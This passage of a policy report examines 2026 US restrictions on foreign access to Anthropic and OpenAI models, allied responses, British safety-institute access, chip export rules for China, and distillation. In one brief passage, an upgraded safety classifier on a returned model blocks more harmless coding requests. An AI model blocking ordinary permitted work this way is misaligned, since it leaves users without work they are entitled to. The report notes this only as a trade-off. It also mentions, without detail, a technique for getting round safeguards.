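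Foreign buyers would be affected by how a court decides whether remote use is an export. If the court ruled that it is not, they would gain some legal protection against another cut-off, which no American official has offered them. If the court sided with the Commerce Department, Commerce alone could interrupt access to any hosted American model by private letter, without consulting the State Department about the allies affected.

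### The search for "trusted partner" status

G7 leaders met at Evian in France on 15 June, three days after the order. European governments mostly came to ask for an exception. According to The National (2026), they planned to avoid Trump's quarrel with Anthropic and lobby for recognition as trusted partners. They spoke mainly with Lutnick, on the margins of the opening dinner. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* reports that a source told Reuters the partners might be countries or companies. These partners would be able to use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

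France's president, Emmanuel Macron, appealed to American self-interest. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be switched off at any moment, as Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, pointed out that the American and European financial systems are connected, so a weakness in European software can hurt Americans too.

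Accounts differ on how directly the leaders discussed the order. Macron said he made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the best AI to itself (Newsday, 2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the leaders did not discuss the directive and reached nothing conclusive. The nine statements that the leaders adopted unanimously support the latter point, since they covered subjects such as critical minerals, cancer and migrant smuggling, and none dealt with access to AI models. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) described a plan for a "platform" on which democracies would agree common standards and share information about security risks, but he mentioned no right to use anyone's models. Ministers were to finish the work in September.

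In a second letter to Anthropic on 26 June, Lutnick used "trusted partners" to mean American organisations. He allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not address Fable 5. Access to Mythos 5 now depended, in effect, on a person's employer rather than their nationality, so a French engineer at an approved American company could use it but a French government agency could not. Axios quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

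### The end of the order

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly for foreigners. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about its international partners. Lifting the licence requirement was therefore not enough on its own to give allies access to Mythos 5.

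In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on how it releases present and future models, and to report malicious use. Sobhan reports that Commerce may restore the restrictions if the company breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. The company separately promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing.

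All of these legal conditions on access apply to Anthropic, so its customers cannot do anything to keep their access. A Japanese power company could follow every rule in its contract and still lose Fable 5 because Anthropic reported an incident to Washington late. The phrase "if circumstances change" is even broader, since it covers events that neither Anthropic nor its customers control.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests during routine coding more often than before.

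### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Before the government had finished dealing with Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed to a staged release, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company thought best.

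This was a request, and OpenAI broke no law by considering a refusal. But Commerce had just shut down a competitor's product, two hours before the working week ended on the US west coast. RUSI notes more generally that a government can compel what companies now offer voluntarily. Because the limits also applied to most Americans, allies could not complain that Washington had treated them worse than its own public, though they could still object that only Washington had a say in who would get access next.

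Trump's own supporters disagreed about the policy. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), his former AI adviser David Sacks warned that restricting the best models departed from the strategy of winning a global race by encouraging innovation. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* describes a later programme, Gold Eagle, as turning the voluntary request into something closer to a gate. The article notes that on the day of that news, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark.

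The executive order had given officials until the start of August to design the framework. On 4 August, the White House showed a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but decided not to publish it. Only companies that might take part would know the details, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reported industry fears that firms outside the meeting would not join because they knew too little about the framework. It also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". By September, organisations on the left and the right had jointly asked the White House to release the framework.

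There is a fair argument for keeping secret the exact test that makes a model "covered". If the NSA published it, a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government would learn what the Americans can measure. That argument hardly applies to the rules on who may be a trusted partner, because an allied hospital system or electricity company could know what security standards it must meet without learning anything about the test. A government can also claim access to models publicly. RUSI points out that the EU's AI Act sets out when officials may demand information from developers and evaluate their models.

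### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain had a better claim than most to trusted partner status. Its AI Security Institute, created in 2023, tests leading companies' models before release, and it had spent weeks looking for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint, relaying a Politico report, quotes a senior official who said that both companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The US government also wanted time to secure American systems first.

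Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. That fits the official's account if the Americans had tested Astra first. Britain would then have lost its priority for one model, which is much less serious than losing access altogether. But some in Britain feared that only Washington would check frontier AI in future, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

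The White House reportedly gave way within weeks. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after quiet lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher calls the September step an order, while Mint calls it a request. An order would have left the companies less freedom than a request, but neither account mentions a legal instrument.

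After the McMahon Act of 1946, Britain needed twelve years and a change in American law to regain full nuclear cooperation. This time a minister could negotiate renewed access in about a month because no law prohibited it. No law protects that access either, and the same dispute could recur with the next new model. Because lobbying worked, other allies may conclude that a good relationship with the White House is worth more than a good record on security.

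### Which steps bound anyone

A commitment is binding if its terms are stated and breaking it would either hurt the party that made it or face a legal obstacle. By that standard, the steps the United States took in 2026 bound the companies in several ways but included no binding commitment to its allies.

| Date | Step | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic widens Project Glasswing to more allied organisations | Ambiguous | States an aim, with no guaranteed period of access |
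| 2 June | Executive order on covered frontier models | Ambiguous | Leaves "trusted partners" undefined and creates no enforceable rights |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding on Anthropic | Carries criminal and civil penalties, with no end date |
| 17 June | G7 plan for a cooperation platform | Ambiguous | Promises talks and common standards, not access |
| Late June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Ambiguous | Has no legal force, but follows a forced shutdown |
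| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns to listed US organisations | Ambiguous for users | Lutnick may change the list at any time |
| 30 June | Licence requirement ends | Ambiguous for users, binding on Anthropic | Commerce may restore it if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change |
| August | Vetting framework | Ambiguous | Voluntary and unpublished |
| September and October | Britain's institute loses and regains early access | Ambiguous | Rests on private requests with no published terms |

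The June order was quite clear about what Anthropic had to do, but it made the supply of models to allies less certain.

Ferren describes Pax Silica as the State Department's flagship effort on AI and supply chain security, intended to support an American-led AI ecosystem with dependable supplies. Participants got no exemption on 12 June, because the licence requirement covered every destination in the world. A joint declaration cannot create such an exemption by itself, since Commerce's power comes from an act of Congress. An ally could rely more confidently on a hosted model if Commerce wrote an exemption into its export rules, or at least published a licensing policy that it would have to withdraw in public.

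### The case for discretion and the allies' complaint

The United States has good reasons to avoid an unconditional promise of access. A developer may discover only after release what its model can do or how easily users can get around the safeguards. A government that had guaranteed access would then have to break its word or leave a dangerous tool in use. Foreign access also adds accounts that an adversary might take over, and distillation works through any account that can send enough queries.

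Before June, Ferren explains, the White House hoped American companies and agencies would use the new models to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools. Testing a model in the United States first gives American defenders a head start.

But cutting off allied defenders also uses up that time. Ferren cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind the best American ones. The order lasted 18 days, which is a fifth of a three-month lead or about 7 per cent of an eight-month lead. American forces are also exposed, because US bases in Japan depend on local electricity, water and communications. A flaw that a Japanese utility missed because it had lost its best tool could therefore affect US military operations.

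Preventing theft is a weaker argument for the order than it first appears. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's institute, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, the weights are most at risk on the companies' own systems. Cutting off a customer in Paris who uses a hosted model does nothing to protect the weights on those systems.

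Allied leaders objected to Washington cutting off access without warning and without disclosing its reasons, though they did not dispute that it may restrict dangerous models. Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the danger, but thought the response "strictly nationalist". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned the other G7 leaders that the ban showed the risk of relying on American models. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

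Washington could answer most of that complaint and keep its discretion. Just Security suggests that Commerce publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and the chance that other models would face the same treatment. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Commerce could also have exempted the Glasswing partners on the first day. They were known organisations that had to meet security requirements, and Lutnick did exempt named organisations in his letter of 26 June. Within two days of the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, had asked him to lift the restrictions.

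### What allies did

Much of what looks like a response to the order began before it. The European Commission had already presented its technological sovereignty package in early June, which proposed support for European cloud services, AI and chips. Its plans for "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, came from the same effort. The order gave supporters of these plans a better argument, but it can't have caused them. The same is true of Latam-GPT, a Latin American model that Chile's president announced in February, and of Singapore's decision to build its national models on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

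The order's influence on one British project is less clear. After the G7 summit, RUSI wrote that a coalition including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had just announced it would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Companies of that size rarely agree on such a project in a week or two, so the discussions probably began before 12 June. The order may have affected the announcement's timing or wording.

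Macron made the clearest new promise, telling reporters at Evian that France would put more money into its own AI industry in case international cooperation broke down. Newsday calls this an insurance policy but doesn't report an amount. At the same summit, Aidan Gomez urged the G7 democracies to make sure they produced the world's two most capable AIs. Gomez runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, which would benefit from his proposal.

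Leicht estimates that a joint allied project to build frontier models would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. No allied commitment made since June comes close to that. At that cost, a short interruption of two models would be unlikely to push an ally from hedging to building, in the terms of the earlier example. Only a severe fear of another cut-off would justify spending that much, and the allies would still have to buy most of the chips from American companies.

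A cheaper aim is AI latency, the ability to build a competitive model fairly quickly without yet having done so. The idea comes from nuclear policy, in which a country such as Japan has the plants and engineers to make a bomb but has chosen not to. An ally would keep a trained team, a large computing centre and a decent domestic model, and scale up only if its supplier became unreliable. This would give the ally some protection and bargaining power, since the supplier would know that a cut-off might create a competitor.

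Latency is harder to keep in AI, however. A latent nuclear state has a fixed target, because a bomb design that worked in 1945 still works, but the AI frontier moves every few months. A team that could match today's best model in a year would finish with a model a year out of date, and it would have to keep replacing its chips to stay that close. Latency would also not help immediately after a cut-off, when a hospital or ministry needs something that already works.

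Open-weight models are better suited to that emergency, and many of the best are Chinese. RUSI notes that Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and that the Chinese company Huawei promotes DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. It expects American restrictions to push more countries toward Chinese models. This forecast is reasonable, but Qwen was already popular before June, so its popularity isn't evidence that the order had this effect. An ally that kept a Chinese model on its own machines as a reserve would be hedging, and many countries could plausibly do this. None of the responses described here amounts to defection.

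After the order, allies most visibly moved closer to Washington. European leaders asked for trusted partner status, and British ministers lobbied for early access and apparently got it. Britain did not align with the Trump administration on everything, since it still disagrees about regulation and wants international safety standards. But it also plans to use frontier AI to protect government departments from cyberattacks, which will probably mean relying more on American companies. Allies can ask for better terms while also preparing a fallback, although asking is much easier.

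### What would show that the order caused hedging

A useful test would start with governments that decided after 12 June to pay for some form of redundancy they would not have bought without the order. A new AI research centre may be ordinary industrial policy, since a country might want the jobs and tax revenue even with a perfectly reliable supplier. Spare computing capacity that mostly sits idle, or a second model provider that a ministry rarely uses, makes little sense except as protection against a cut-off.

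A rise in spending on backup capacity after the order would not show that the order caused it, because governments were already spending more on AI and better Chinese models made a fallback more attractive during the same months. One could estimate the order's effect by comparing countries that had used Mythos with similar countries that had not. If, to use invented figures, spending on backup capacity rose by 40 per cent over a year in the first group and 30 per cent in the second, a first estimate of the effect would be 10 percentage points. That might well be too low, because governments that had never used Mythos also saw the cut-off and could have increased their spending in response.

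Comparing customers of different American companies would be more revealing. If Anthropic's foreign customers looked for alternatives while OpenAI's did not, they probably saw the order as part of Anthropic's quarrel with the administration. If both groups added suppliers outside the United States, it is more likely that they no longer trusted the US government. Moving from Anthropic to OpenAI would protect a customer from the effects of that quarrel, but would give little protection from wider government restrictions on American models, as the limits on GPT-5.6 showed.

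Usage records and government contracts could also count against the hedging explanation. If allied use of Fable 5 returned to its earlier trend in July, and new government contracts still relied on a single American supplier without a tested fallback, the order would have changed what allies said more than what they did. The AI companies have the usage figures, and public procurement records should contain many of the contracts. Budgets will take longer to show any change, because most allies had settled their 2026 spending before the order. France's 2027 budget is the first regular one that could fund Macron's promise.

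## Chip sales to China

About every ten months since 2022, the United States has changed the terms on which China can buy AI chips. Supporters of selling argue that a steady supply of American chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on them and leave China's own chipmakers short of customers. Opponents reply that China will build its own chips regardless, so sales only help its AI laboratories in the meantime. Neither side can prove its case, because China has never had a steady supply. But the figures on licences, orders and deliveries rule out the simplest version of each argument.

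### American rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It wanted to slow China's development of advanced weapons and military AI. *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*, a 2022 article by lawyers on Mondaq, called further significant changes "virtually guaranteed".

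The first change came a year later, when BIS replaced one of its technical tests with a limit on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power for its size. It also required licences for exports to more countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, then sold China a weaker chip, the H20, that stayed within the new limits.

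In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 too, by requiring a licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded the president to relent in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. That August, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation on the payment. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had booked no H20 sales to China that quarter. By then, Beijing had reportedly banned the H20 as a security risk, and Nvidia had stopped making it, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025).

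In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, if the US government got a 25 per cent cut. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, set out the formal terms. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such exports, but would now judge each application separately. Exporters had to certify that American customers would not wait longer for their own chips. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test every batch. BIS could still refuse an application that met all these conditions. Nvidia still could not sell China its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

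The rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 mainly covers chips outside China. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Exporters now need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, a small fraction of what a frontier laboratory uses. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. It separately requires licences for most advanced chips going to those four countries and Brazil.

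BIS maintains that exporting chips for this purpose has been illegal since 2023, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks as a retroactive surprise. BIS had earlier advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. It had also supported a bill to give itself that authority, which Congress has not passed, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The June order against Anthropic raised a similar legal doubt when Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export.

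The day after BIS released the rule, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed chips of the same generation to China. It gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

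### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to write graded access into law with its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, days before Trump took office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, as export specialists discussed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not, and everyone else could buy limited quantities. Companies that met security standards could get general permission to build data centres abroad instead of applying for each shipment. The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains.

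A country in the middle tier could therefore have known in advance how many chips it would get and how its companies might qualify for more. No American promise of AI access since then has been as specific. But BIS had made the rule without a vote in Congress, so the next administration could drop it just as easily. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months until the November 2026 rule formally repealed it, and in the meantime companies had to work out which parts still mattered. In May 2026, BIS had to clarify that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences. That requirement dated from 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section, according to Hogan Lovells (2026).

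The November rule is looser than the Diffusion Rule for most countries because it ends the worldwide licence requirement for chips and the control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). It is stricter about small quantities because, according to WilmerHale, the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the new threshold without a licence.

Nobody knows whether the middle tier would have accepted its quotas or looked for another supplier. Few could have switched to Chinese chips at the time. In ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Eric Xu acknowledges that Huawei cannot make enough chips even for customers in China.

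### The dependence argument and the reply

Nvidia's chips are faster than Chinese ones, and most AI engineers learned to program with its software. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, Huawei loses customers and money it would use to improve its own. Programmers also have less reason to write software for Huawei's chips, which makes those chips less attractive to later buyers. The United States keeps the power to stop selling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted American technology to be "the global standard", and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision to allow H200 sales as good for the American technology ecosystem. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have hoped that selling an older chip would slow China's move to its own chips without giving up the American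 lead.

The reply is that China treats chips as a matter of national security and will pay for its own industry even when foreign chips are better and cheaper. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for more domestically made chips seven years before the American controls. Xu says Chinese chips are less powerful but their supply is guaranteed, and that people in China will not accept outsiders deciding what the country can have. If he is right about the government, selling H200s mainly gives Chinese laboratories computing power during the years when their shortage is worst. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* estimates that a cluster of 10,000 H200s could train a model of roughly the GPT-4 generation.

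Beijing's conduct partly supports both arguments. Chinese officials worried that imports would slow domestic chipmakers, and they considered making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Their worry suggests that foreign sales do affect the domestic industry. But if Beijing can restrict purchases, it can also stop Chinese companies from becoming dependent on American chips, whatever Washington offers.

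### Licences, orders and deliveries

In January 2026, Chinese officials told some companies to buy H200s only when "necessary" and did not define the word. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) suggests the vagueness was deliberate, since it let Beijing relax the limit if Chinese models fell too far behind. Business Standard's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms* reports that by May, Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but no chips had arrived. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that Beijing was holding back purchases to keep investment in its own industry.

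Beijing relented a little in July to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026). A state planning agency approved each purchase individually, much as BIS reviewed each export. Kessler still called shipments "trivial" that month. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported a large stockpile just outside the mainland.

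| Stage | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese demand expected for 2026 | More than 2 million |
| American licences, at the limit reported in May | About 750,000 |
| Beijing's planned approvals, reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Held in Hong Kong, November | About 600,000 |
| Received by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 |

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips, from two unnamed sources, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter to late October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) notes that this total may include chips other than the H200. Even if all of that revenue came from the 600,000 chips, they would have sold for $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of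 the stockpile as sold, or the sources' number is too high.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 20 November, after the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" for H200s while China tries to develop its own chips. The remark fits the view that China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever chips it can buy. It fits the dependence argument equally well, because even if steady sales from the start would have kept China buying, a buyer that lost the H20 overnight would be foolish to rely on the H200.

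Chinese companies still want American chips, and Beijing's limits account for much of the shortfall in H200 orders. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were each reportedly ready to buy more than 200,000 H200s if Beijing allowed it. By the end of October, sellers on China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

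### How far Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's

*Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026) reports figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Of about 2 million AI chips shipped to Chinese data centres, Nvidia supplied 678,000, or 34 per cent, and Huawei 572,000, or 28 per cent. Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44 per cent in a year, while nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers in the data sold more. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to zero. Hardly any H200s had arrived by mid-2026, so IDC was presumably counting weaker Nvidia cards that Huang left out.

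Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's mostly in inference, the work of running a finished model. Leading laboratories, including DeepSeek, still use Nvidia chips for training, according to Inc. Russia. H200s are therefore most useful to China for training, which matters most in a race to the frontier. Beijing has followed the same division, letting companies buy some H200s for training and telling them to favour Chinese chips for inference.

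China's chipmakers also cannot meet existing demand. Huawei raised the price of one of its AI chips by 60 per cent, citing a component shortage. In a leaked transcript from May, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says he asked for 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. According to the transcript, Huawei makes about 750,000 chips a year and the shortage will last about three years. The output figure looks low beside IDC's count of 572,000 in six months, but the price rise is good evidence that the shortage is real.

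As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, moderate H200 sales would take few customers from it. They would add to China's computing power without doing much to slow its chip industry. The dependence argument would be stronger if Chinese production caught up with demand, because each American chip would then be more likely to replace a Chinese one.

### Why steady access remains untested

The aftermath of the H20 ban is the best evidence that an unreliable supplier speeds up a rival's own production. ServerNews reports that the ban alarmed Beijing, which began pushing companies towards domestic chips while Nvidia was still waiting for permission to sell a better chip. However, the episode only concerns the effect of withdrawing access. It doesn't show whether China would have built less if the H20 had stayed on sale, because the push for self-sufficiency was already under way.

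A licence granted today also has little influence on a plan that takes years. Suppose a Chinese company needs three years to move to domestic chips and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance each year that American supply will continue. The chance of three unbroken years is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Under the invented payoffs used earlier for an ally, a buyer relies on its supplier only if that chance is above two-thirds, which requires a yearly chance of about 87 per cent. A buyer is unlikely to be that confident in a supplier that has changed its rules five times in about four years. The 2026 licences could therefore have failed to keep China dependent even if reliable sales would have succeeded.

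Beijing's own restrictions make the evidence even harder to interpret. When Washington relaxed its rules for the H200, Beijing tightened its own, so companies could never buy freely under both sets of rules. Much of their access came through rented data centres abroad, out of public view. In The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies estimates that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Licensed sales to China, at the autumn's rate, would have been less than $10 billion a year. The difference suggests that renting mattered far more than buying, although Nvidia expects other customers to take the chips and the forecast may include sales lost for other reasons. If renting did matter more, H200 orders were low partly because companies could rent the same computing power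 nearby.

Testing the dependence argument properly would take several years in which both governments left their rules alone. The argument would look right if Chinese companies kept buying American chips and Huawei's orders grew more slowly than its production capacity. If Beijing went on subsidising and favouring domestic chips regardless, the reply to that argument would look right. The November rule makes such a period less likely, and China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures.

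### Distillation

A laboratory short of chips can still learn from the best American models through distillation, which means training its own model on their answers. The answers give it worked examples of how to solve hard problems, which the stronger model's developer could produce only after expensive experiments to find out how to train such a model. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

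A laboratory that distills a stronger model still needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it on, and the stronger model's answers contain only what that model can already do. Distillation is therefore better for catching up than for taking the lead. It also weakens chip controls, because a laboratory that skips many of the experiments needs less computing power to reach a given level.

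On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reports. Developers do routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones, so distillation being common does not rebut the complaint that Chinese companies lacked permission.

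One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, tighter chip rules will not block the main way Chinese developers have been catching up. AI companies can make distillation harder by limiting how many questions a customer may ask or by hiding the model's reasoning, but both measures also make the service worse for the allies and businesses they want to keep.

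## What AI companies promise governments and customers abroad

AI companies set most of the terms on which foreigners use their models, but none can lawfully keep serving a customer once the company's own government forbids it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order against foreign users, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq, and the company chose to work with officials instead of suing. A company can still promise to warn its customers, fight an order, pay for the damage, or hand something over before any order arrives. Microsoft has promised some of these things in Europe, while OpenAI and Anthropic have announced much less.

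### Microsoft's pledge to Europe

Microsoft announced its European digital commitments on 30 April 2025, during a trade dispute between the United States and the EU. It promised that if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure using all legal avenues available". It also promised to put Europeans in charge of the board overseeing its European data centres and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. European partners would have the legal right to use that code if a court made Microsoft suspend those services.

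In September 2025, Microsoft added the pledge to contest such orders to its Data Protection Addendum, part of its standard cloud contract. The clause covers the European Commission and public bodies in the EU, Britain and several other European countries, without requiring them to sign anything new. A French ministry, but not a French bank, could therefore sue Microsoft for complying with an order without contesting it. Microsoft says the addendum also overrides conflicting licence terms, which could matter in a dispute because the company has barred customers from using a service in a way prohibited by "governmental order or decree".

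It is less clear what the ministry could win. To claim more than a token sum, it would probably have to show that the lawsuit Microsoft failed to bring would have succeeded. In an overview of the commitments, Microsoft promises compensation if it hands over data in breach of EU privacy law, but mentions no payment if a service is suspended.

Microsoft also does not promise to keep the service running while it litigates. The overview offers public bodies and heavily regulated companies a move to Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, if a non-European government restricts Microsoft from serving them and it stops "as a result". Microsoft evidently expects that it might have to obey. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2025) add that a promise to litigate is useful only while the US government respects its own courts. Borghem (2025), in *Microsoft's "European digital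 commitments"*, argues that Microsoft appears to act without solving the real problems, though he works for Cleura, a European competitor.

The pledge has a bigger gap for frontier AI. Microsoft promised to contest orders to suspend its own cloud operations, but the June order went to the maker of two models that the cloud platforms resold. An order like that removes one product and leaves the rest of the cloud running, so Microsoft might not have to contest it. The Swiss backup would not help either, because the right to use Microsoft's code does not include a right to use Anthropic's or OpenAI's weights.

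### OpenAI's partnerships with countries and NATO

OpenAI offers partner countries benefits such as nationwide chatbot access in the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026) warns that siding with one superpower's companies does not guarantee a country the best models in a crisis. Leicht considers most of OpenAI's Stargate deals with individual countries too limited to supply a whole economy. He prefers agreements between governments and developers that set guarantees for all of a country's businesses. He thinks ordinary API terms are rarely enforceable, and that the young companies offering them are still experimenting with prices and products.

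In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that the company was giving NATO's core institutions "access to advanced cybersecurity models". They get access through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, and have used up to 300 billion tokens a month. The EU agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry also have access.

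OpenAI wrote only one thing about the future, that it "will continue working with" governments and other partners. The announcement specifies no duration, notice period or fallback. NATO's contract may contain such terms, which NATO could enforce, but it could not enforce a public statement of goodwill in court. Many of the people who defend NATO's networks are not American, so an order worded like the June one would cut them off unless Washington exempted them.

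OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) also commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services, in the United States and abroad. In Fearon's terms, this money becomes a sunk cost as OpenAI spends it, so it doesn't make dropping these customers later any more expensive. The commitment may cost OpenAI well below $1 billion if it counts access to its own models at list price.

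European defenders are using the models heavily without committing to one supplier. Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) quotes Dylan Browne, who runs NATO's communications agency, as expecting the experience to help the agency "evaluate competing solutions". ENISA and its partner CERT-EU used several companies' models to review 27 software projects for flaws. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent as real.

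A defender would still need at least one good supplier outside the United States to be safe from a general American restriction. NATO's heavy use of American models is evidence against the idea that the June order scared allies away from them, at least in cybersecurity, where doing without them could leave serious flaws unfixed.

### Anthropic's terms for foreign defenders and Chinese-owned companies

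Anthropic's announcement on Project Glasswing set firmer obligations for foreign organisations than for the company itself. Each new participant had to "meet our security requirements" before getting access, and Anthropic decided who qualified. The company presented expansion overseas as an intention ("we intend"). The announcement did not cover what would happen if a government forbade access, and nothing in it would have helped a Japanese participant that lost the model ten days later.

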